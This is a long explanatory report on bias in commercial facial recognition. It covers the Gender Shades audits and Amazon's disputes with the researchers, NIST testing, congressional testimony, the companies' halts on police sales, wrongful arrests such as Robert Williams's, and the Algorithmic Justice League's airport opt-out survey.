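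IBM reported that its updated classifier mislabelled 3.46 percent of darker-skinned women on its own copy of the benchmark, but it counted only answers with a confidence above 99 percent. The auditors measured 16.97 percent, or 46 wrong labels among 271 women. (ITIF cited both figures but wrongly gave 16.97 percent as the result of the first study, which was 34.7 percent.) To use invented numbers, if the threshold discarded 70 of the 271 answers, including 39 of the wrong ones, 7 mistakes would remain among 201 women. The error rate would be 3.5 percent, and 70 women would have no label. A low error rate above a threshold means little unless the company also reports how many people in each group fell below it.

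It also matters whether customers use the threshold. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, one of two police forces known to use Rekognition, told the website Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." This damaged Amazon's defence, which had relied on its recommended threshold. However, the office was describing searches for suspects, not gender labels, and said it used the results only as leads. Chris Adzima, an analyst there, told O'Brien that the software's bias does not carry over because an officer makes the final choice from the most likely matches among about 350,000 mugshots. Although officers can reject a bad match, they can't choose someone the software has left off the list.

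Wood and ITIF also objected, correctly, that the auditors had used an old version of Amazon's program. Kairos had updated its program too by the time the results came out. Buolamwini asked how many customers had moved to Amazon's new version, since older versions often stay in use. The celebrity test of October 2019 suggests that Amazon's update had fixed most of the problem with gender labels, but the August 2018 result still describes what Amazon was selling at the time.

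Finally, Wood presented two of Amazon's own tests. In one, the latest version of Rekognition labelled the gender of 12,000 people, 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, with no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. In the other, Amazon compared photographs from parliamentary websites with a million other faces and got no false matches at 99 percent confidence. Buolamwini objected that Amazon had not disclosed the pictures, and other researchers objected that ethnicity is a poor stand-in for skin type. The objection about ethnicity is sound in general but doesn't explain much here, because a version that still failed on 31 percent of darker-skinned women would have made about 300 mistakes on the 1,000 African American women. It matters more that Wood did not publish the error rates, say where the faces came from or state how many answers fell below the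 threshold. He also did not report how many true matches the software missed in the matching test, a number that a strict threshold tends to increase.

### Who could get the photographs

Punke complained that outside testers "refused to make their training data and testing parameters publicly available". Auditors don't train the systems they test, so he presumably meant the test photographs. The record of whether these were available is confusing. The 2018 paper invited readers to download the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark from the project's website. Buolamwini and Raji later wrote that nobody outside had received it before their retest in August 2018. By spring 2019, according to Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*, the website offered it under a licence that IBM and Microsoft could not obtain. The Algorithmic Justice League has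 since withdrawn it.

Most likely, the download always required a licence, the auditors granted none until after the retest, and companies never qualified for one. If so, Punke was right that Amazon could not get the original pictures. But the 2018 paper explained how to build a substitute from government websites, and IBM built one that way. Wood's post also shows that Amazon had already collected parliamentary portraits for its matching test.

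### The researchers' letter

In spring 2019 a group of researchers published an open letter against Wood's and Punke's posts. Buolamwini dates it to March, and newspapers first covered it on 3 April. Metz and Singer, in *AI experts question Amazon’s facial-recognition technology*, counted at least 25 signatures, and Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon’s Rekognition* soon reported about 45. Early signatories included Yoshua Bengio, who had just won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at AWS. Gebru, who also signed, was defending her own work. Other signatories worked for Google, Microsoft and Facebook, which gave them expertise, but those companies competed with Amazon.

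The letter's main technical objection was to Wood's claim that analysis and recognition are unrelated. VentureBeat's *Prominent AI researchers call on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition facial analysis* reports the researchers' reply that many in the field regard the two as closely related, and that developers can use recognition datasets to train analysis programs. Bias in one is therefore "cause for concern in the other". This reasonable claim makes a gender audit grounds for testing recognition for similar faults, without predicting the results. The researchers also argued that it hardly mattered whether the auditors had used Rekognition as Amazon intended, since the Oregon sheriff didn't either. They warned of "automation bias", people's tendency to trust a computer's answer more than it deserves.

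The letter demanded that Amazon stop selling Rekognition to police, arguing that no law or required standard ensured that police would use it without infringing civil liberties. That argument does not depend on the 31 percent and would apply even to an accurate program. Punke had also asked for national legislation, including guidelines on human review and public reporting, but he wanted sales to continue in the meantime. Amazon kept selling to police until June 2020.

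### Tests of recognition itself

Two US government bodies tested whether recognition had the same fault. In her testimony, Buolamwini cited a February 2019 study of 11 commercial recognition systems that the Department of Homeland Security had tested. Of the factors the researchers examined, the amount of light a person's skin reflected had the largest effect on accuracy. The systems were slower and less accurate on people with darker skin.

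NIST published a much larger study in December 2019, covering 189 algorithms from most of the industry. In one-to-one matching, a false positive means the software accepts two different people as the same person. NIST found that false positives were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. African American women often had the highest rates. A large ratio can still mean a low error rate. If an algorithm wrongly matched one pair of white faces in 100,000, a hundredfold increase would mean one pair in 1,000. But in a search through hundreds of thousands of mugshots, that rate could produce hundreds of wrong candidates.

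These results support the letter on its most important point. Unequal accuracy was common in recognition too, and the women whom the gender classifiers mislabelled were often the worst affected. The results also support Wood's narrower point that recognition needs its own tests. An audit of gender classifiers using African and European parliamentarians could not have revealed the size of the differences in recognition or the high error rates for Asian faces. Neither study settles how accurate Rekognition was. It was not among the 189 algorithms NIST tested, and Wood had written that NIST could not test it outside Amazon's own servers.

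## From audit to campaign: the League, Coded Bias and limits on police use

### Testimony and art

Buolamwini presented the audit results to the House oversight committee on 22 May 2019. In her written testimony, she asked for a moratorium on police use of facial recognition and other facial analysis until there were rules to hold the police accountable.

An audit of gender labels could not justify that request on its own, so she devoted much of the testimony to cases outside the laboratory. Amara Majeed, a student at Brown University, received death threats after facial recognition wrongly identified her as a suspect in the 2019 Easter bombings in Sri Lanka. In Brooklyn, 134 tenants of two rent-stabilised buildings had filed an objection to their landlord's plan for a face recognition entry system. More than 90 percent of the residents were people of colour. The tenants said the landlord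 had not obtained their consent or asked the supplier how accurate the system was for different groups.

Buolamwini testified that police in South Wales had a false positive rate of 91 percent and had stored the faces of more than 2,400 innocent people. The 91 percent is the share of the software's alerts that were wrong, not the share of passers-by it misidentified, so there were also about 240 correct alerts. If the cameras had scanned half a million people (an invented figure), 2,400 false alerts would mean one error for every 200 or so people scanned. Almost nobody in a crowd is on a police watchlist, so even a fairly accurate system can produce mostly false alerts.

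Buolamwini also asked Congress to require opt-in consent for consumer products and to protect auditors, whose methods arguably break US anti-hacking law. She had first sought voluntary commitments through the Safe Face Pledge, which the League and a Georgetown privacy centre launched in late 2018. It asked companies to reduce bias, disclose how they used the technology and rule out lethal uses. Very few sellers signed, and several of the best-known refused. Congress has not passed the moratorium. Four members introduced a bill in June 2020 to ban most government use, but Common Dreams (2021) reported the following May that there were still no federal rules.

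The League also reaches people who would never read an audit. The Museum of Fine Arts in Boston and the Barbican Centre in London have shown Buolamwini's work. In her spoken-word video *AI, Ain't I A Woman?*, commercial programs fail on the faces of Oprah Winfrey, Serena Williams and Michelle Obama, whom Microsoft's software described as a "young man". Buolamwini chose these pictures because the software failed on them, so the video doesn't show how often it fails, as the audit does.

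### Coded Bias

Shalini Kantayya's documentary *Coded Bias* premiered at the Sundance festival in January 2020. It follows Buolamwini from the white mask to the congressional hearing and also covers other people in conflict with automated systems. The Brooklyn tenants organise against their landlord. Silkie Carlo, who runs the campaign group Big Brother Watch, observes police face-scanning in London, where officers stop a 14-year-old Black schoolboy after a false match. A teacher in Houston fights a program that rated his work. PBS broadcast the film in March 2021, and Netflix released it worldwide in April. Reviews were mostly favourable, and it received an Emmy nomination.

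The film moves quickly from a test of gender labels to police searches and door locks, which use different software. This is mostly fair as an argument about how companies worked. The audit was a good reason to test the companies' other products, as the researchers had argued in their letter, and NIST's results, published a month before the premiere, supported this. The London scene also shows a false match directly and doesn't depend on the audit. But the film does little to stop viewers from applying the audit's error rates to police software, as many newspaper readers probably had. It also includes a Houston program that did not analyze faces.

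Error rates mattered least in the housing case, because many tenants did not want their landlord to have their facial data, however well the lock worked.

No one seems to have reliably measured the film's effect on opinion or law, and it came too late to have caused some of the changes it might be credited with. The Brooklyn landlord dropped the plan in November 2019, before the premiere. The three big American companies limited police use in June 2020, when only festival audiences had seen the film.

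### The companies withdraw

| Date | Company | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 8 June 2020 | IBM | Told Congress it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition or analysis software |
| 10 June 2020 | Amazon | Halted police use of its facial recognition for one year |
| 11 June 2020 | Microsoft | Said it would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until a national law governed it |
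| 18 May 2021 | Amazon | Extended the halt with no end date |
| 21 June 2022 | Microsoft | Announced the retirement of its gender, age and emotion classifiers, with a year's grace for existing customers |

The timing of the announcements in the first three rows suggests that they were a response to protests rather than to the audits. A Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd on 25 May 2020, and all three announcements came during the protests that followed. Amazon had by then resisted two years of pressure. Privacy SOS, a blog of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in Massachusetts, reported that by the summer of 2018, 70 organisations, hundreds of thousands of petitioners, some shareholders and some employees had asked Amazon to stop selling to police. The ACLU had also just run a test in which Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with mugshots. Amazon kept selling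 after the gender audit and the researchers' letter in 2019. CRN's *AWS Bans Cops From Using Rekognition For One Year* reports that Andy Jassy, the head of AWS, was still defending police use in February 2020.

The protests probably determined when the companies acted. By then, the audits, the ACLU's test and NIST's study had made racial bias the standard objection to the technology, which helps explain why companies responding to protests about police racism chose to give up this product. How much each contributed is guesswork. Amazon didn't mention bias in its announcement and said it hoped to give Congress time to write rules. WHDH, a Boston television station, reported that Amazon gave no reason when it extended the halt.

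The companies also gave up less by withdrawing than it appeared from the headlines. IBM had already removed facial recognition from its public API nine months earlier, and Microsoft said it had no US police departments as customers.

Microsoft's 2022 decision is more closely connected to *Gender Shades*, because it removed the feature the audit had tested. The classifier had done well in the 2018 retest, so poor accuracy was no longer the problem. Microsoft said it removed the feature because software that guesses traits such as gender can expose people to stereotyping, discrimination or denial of services. Keyes had raised a similar objection, which better accuracy would not resolve.

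### What Amazon's halt covers

Amazon first announced a halt to "police use of Amazon's facial recognition technology" and exempted groups that use Rekognition to find trafficked people and missing children. The halt in its service terms is narrower. According to AWS, it applies to police departments that use the face comparison feature in criminal investigations, and police may still use the feature to look for missing persons. For *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium*, Computer Weekly checked archived copies of the terms and found that this wording was in place by 26 June 2020, about two weeks after the announcement.

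The halt does not cover gender labels. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* still lists gender among the attributes the program returns for each face, so Amazon kept selling the feature that Buolamwini and Raji had tested, even after Microsoft withdrew its own.

Critics have accused Amazon of breaking its promise at least twice. In January 2024 the news site FedScoop found Rekognition in a Justice Department list of AI projects. The FBI planned to use it to find images containing nudity, weapons or explosives, which does not require face comparison. Amazon said nothing in the list showed a breach. The FBI would not tell Computer Weekly which functions it could use, and Amazon did not say directly whether the halt applies to federal agencies.

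Amazon's terms suggest that the halt may not cover every law enforcement agency. Another passage sets conditions for any "Law Enforcement Agency" that uses face comparison in criminal investigations. A trained person must examine the evidence independently before acting on a match, and the agency must publish a description of how it uses the software. Amazon links to an FBI statement as a model. These conditions would have little purpose if the halt covered every such agency.

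The second accusation came from Charles Forrest, a former employee who took Amazon to a British employment tribunal. He claimed the company had supplied Rekognition for the UK's Police National Database, which holds millions of mugshots. Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition* cautioned that nobody had verified his documents and that some of them seemed to treat any use of AWS as use of Rekognition. Amazon denied breaching the halt.

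The halt was still in Amazon's terms dated 11 May 2026, so it very probably still holds in December 2026. It is a promise, and Amazon can withdraw it by editing a web page. Caitlin Seeley George of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, made this point to the Daily Dot when Amazon extended the halt, and argued that only a federal law would be enough.

After the halts, other companies could still sell facial recognition to the police, and most departments had never bought it from these three companies. The best-known wrongful arrest involving facial recognition in the United States began with a search that did not use their software.

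### Robert Williams

In 2018 a man stole several watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the police sent a blurry still from the security video to the Michigan State Police, whose software returned an old driver's licence photo of Robert Williams, a Black man from the suburb of Farmington Hills. Williams was nowhere near the store at the time of the theft.

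Detectives then showed a line-up including his photo to a security contractor for the store. She had not been there that day and had seen the thief only in the same poor video. Her choice added almost no independent evidence, because the software had already picked Williams for his resemblance to the man in the footage. A detective applied for an arrest warrant without telling the magistrate how weak the match and the line-up were.

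In January 2020 officers arrested Williams at home in front of his wife and two young daughters. He spent thirty hours in a crowded, dirty cell. Prosecutors later dropped the charges, and the police called their own investigation "shoddy", according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). The ACLU says this was the first publicly reported case of a false match leading to a wrongful arrest.

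Williams sued in April 2021. *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (White, 2024) reports that the city settled on 28 June 2024 and agreed to pay him $300,000. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) sets out the new police rules, which matter more to everyone else. Police may not hold a line-up based on a match alone, and a match plus a line-up can never justify a warrant. The detective must document independent evidence and get two supervisors to sign off. Analysts must also record how many other photos of the same person were in the database but did not come up. A match deserves less trust if the software returned one old picture of a man but missed four others.

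The city also agreed to review every case since 2017 in which police had used the technology to get an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. Williams was mostly satisfied, though he had wanted the police to stop using the software entirely.

### More arrests, and the law in 2026

Other wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition followed Williams's. In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking, though the carjacker had not been visibly pregnant. By June 2026 more than a dozen wrongful arrests in the United States had been linked to the technology, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. Dillon, the man in that story, told Florida police he had been more than 300 miles from the crime, but they trusted the match. In July 2025 US marshals arrested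 a Tennessee grandmother named Lipps at gunpoint. She spent about six months in jail and is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*.

We cannot work out from these cases how often a search ends in a wrongful arrest, because US police departments rarely publish how many searches they run. The known cases are probably an undercount. Phil Mayor, one of Williams's lawyers, told White that people charged after a match and a line-up often face strong pressure to plead guilty, especially if they have a criminal record.

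The evidence that the software is less accurate on Black faces comes from controlled tests such as NIST's. The arrests alone don't prove it, because most people in Detroit are Black, so most people wrongly arrested there would be Black even if the software were equally accurate for everyone.

Police departments usually respond with a rule that a match is only a lead. Detroit adopted one after arresting Williams, and then arrested Woodruff. The ACLU of Maryland, an advocacy group, says that in most of the known cases the police had received such a warning and made the arrest anyway. Its claim fits a case in Florence, Kentucky, where a detective arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024 although, according to his complaint, the department's policy already treated matches as leads. Prosecutors dropped the case after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank.

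On 6 November 2026 federal judge Chad Meredith let Osorio's lawsuit go ahead. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also refused, at this stage, to give the detective the immunity that often protects officers from such suits. If other courts agree, a detective who ignores the "lead only" rule could face personal liability. But this is an early ruling by one trial court, and the detective denies wrongdoing.

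Elsewhere, only some places limit police use of facial recognition. San Francisco banned city use of the technology eight days before Buolamwini's testimony, and Boston and the state of Maine later passed their own limits. A New Jersey committee has advanced a bill to restrict the use of matches in arrest warrants. Since February 2025, the European Union has barred police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions that include searches for missing people and for suspects in serious crimes.

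American border and immigration agencies, however, have expanded their use of facial recognition. A rule that took effect in December 2025 lets officers photograph every non-citizen who enters or leaves the country. In 2025 immigration officers also began to scan faces on the street with a phone app.

### The airport campaign

The League's largest recent campaign is about airport security. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) compares travellers' faces with their identity documents, and travellers may decline. In 2023 the League started Freedom Flyers, which told people about this right and asked them to report what happened at the checkpoint. Buolamwini was urging Americans to refuse the scans by the end of that year, according to Biometric Update.

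Buolamwini, Raman and Dean (2025), in *Comply to Fly?*, analysed 420 responses from 91 airports. About 74 percent of these travellers said they had received no clear information about the scans, and only four said an officer had asked for their consent. Of the 237 who asked to opt out, 195 succeeded and 29 failed, while the rest were unsure. Another 174 did not ask:

| Reason for not asking to opt out | Travellers |
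|---|---|
| Did not know it was possible | 83 |
| Officer scanned them first | 48 |
| Felt uncomfortable or feared consequences | 35 |
| Simply did not ask | 8 |

Some officers were hostile. A traveller in Seattle reported that an officer called the request "ridiculous", and other travellers said officers told them the scan was mandatory. About a third of those who described their treatment said it was respectful.

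The responses came from volunteers, many of whom the Algorithmic Justice League had reached through its newsletters and social media. The League also told them on the survey form that scans were optional and that some groups were up to 100 times more likely to be misidentified. People who dislike face scans, or who had a bad experience, were surely more likely to respond. The survey is good evidence that officers at many airports ignored or discouraged requests to opt out, but its percentages do not describe travellers in general. Campaigners have still applied them to all travellers. Fight for the Future's *STOP THE SPREAD OF FACIAL RECOGNITION AT AIRPORTS*, which supports a bill to protect the right to opt out, used the League's figure to claim that officers failed to inform "99% of travelers".

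The "100 times" figure also describes the TSA's software poorly. *Comply to Fly?* itself reprints newer numbers from a government oversight board. In 2024, false positives in the TSA's one-to-one matching were 5.36 times as common for the worst-affected group, West African women aged 65 and over, as for the least affected. The software failed to recognise West African travellers 0.21 percent of the time, only slightly above the average. The League's better argument is about consent and what the government might later do with the data. The League asked the TSA to halt the scans while the public debates them.

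The TSA maintains that automated checks improve security and shorten queues, according to The Regulatory Review's *TSA Facial Recognition Raises Traveler Rights Concerns*. Twelve senators from both parties complained in November 2024 that the agency had given Congress no evidence for these claims. The programme grew from 16 airports in early 2023 to more than 250 by May 2025, and the TSA planned to reach over 430.

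### Accuracy, restriction or a ban

The first proposal after *Gender Shades* was to make the software work equally well for everyone, and Microsoft came close to this in labelling gender. Equal accuracy matters to someone who cannot get through a passport gate or is misidentified on camera as a thief.

But greater accuracy also makes a system more attractive to buyers. If an improved program made half as many false matches per search and police then ran three times as many searches, false matches would rise by 50 percent, and there would be far more correct matches. Whether those correct matches are desirable depends on whom the police are looking for. Buolamwini told Congress that authoritarian governments can abuse these tools however accurate they are, and that software that correctly identifies skin type could help police profile people by race.

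Supporters of regulated use think the police can keep the benefits and control the harm. A search can produce a name when there is no witness, or help find a missing child. Human witnesses make mistakes too. If Detroit had required independent evidence in 2020, the false match would have taken some of a detective's time without affecting Williams. The Detroit police now describe a match as a tip, and Mayor, who would prefer that they not have the software, accepts that they can follow it up with "old-fashioned police work".

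Supporters of a ban doubt that police will follow such rules, and the arrests in Detroit and Kentucky give them good reason. Detroit's settlement is a fairer test of regulation than a printed warning, because supervisors must sign off, prosecutors must receive the search records and a court can intervene. But it doesn't protect people whom the software correctly identifies at a protest or outside a clinic. Opponents of mass surveillance see this kind of identification as the main danger, and no improvement in accuracy or police procedure removes it.

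Buolamwini's position lies between restriction and a ban. Early on she wanted more varied training data. In 2019 she asked for a moratorium that would last until communities had helped write the rules, and in 2025 she and her colleagues asked for a halt to facial recognition at airports on similar terms. Both times she left open the possibility of some uses resuming. She has been firmer about consent. In her testimony, she asked that companies scan nobody's face without explicit permission and that no one have to give up face data to keep a home.
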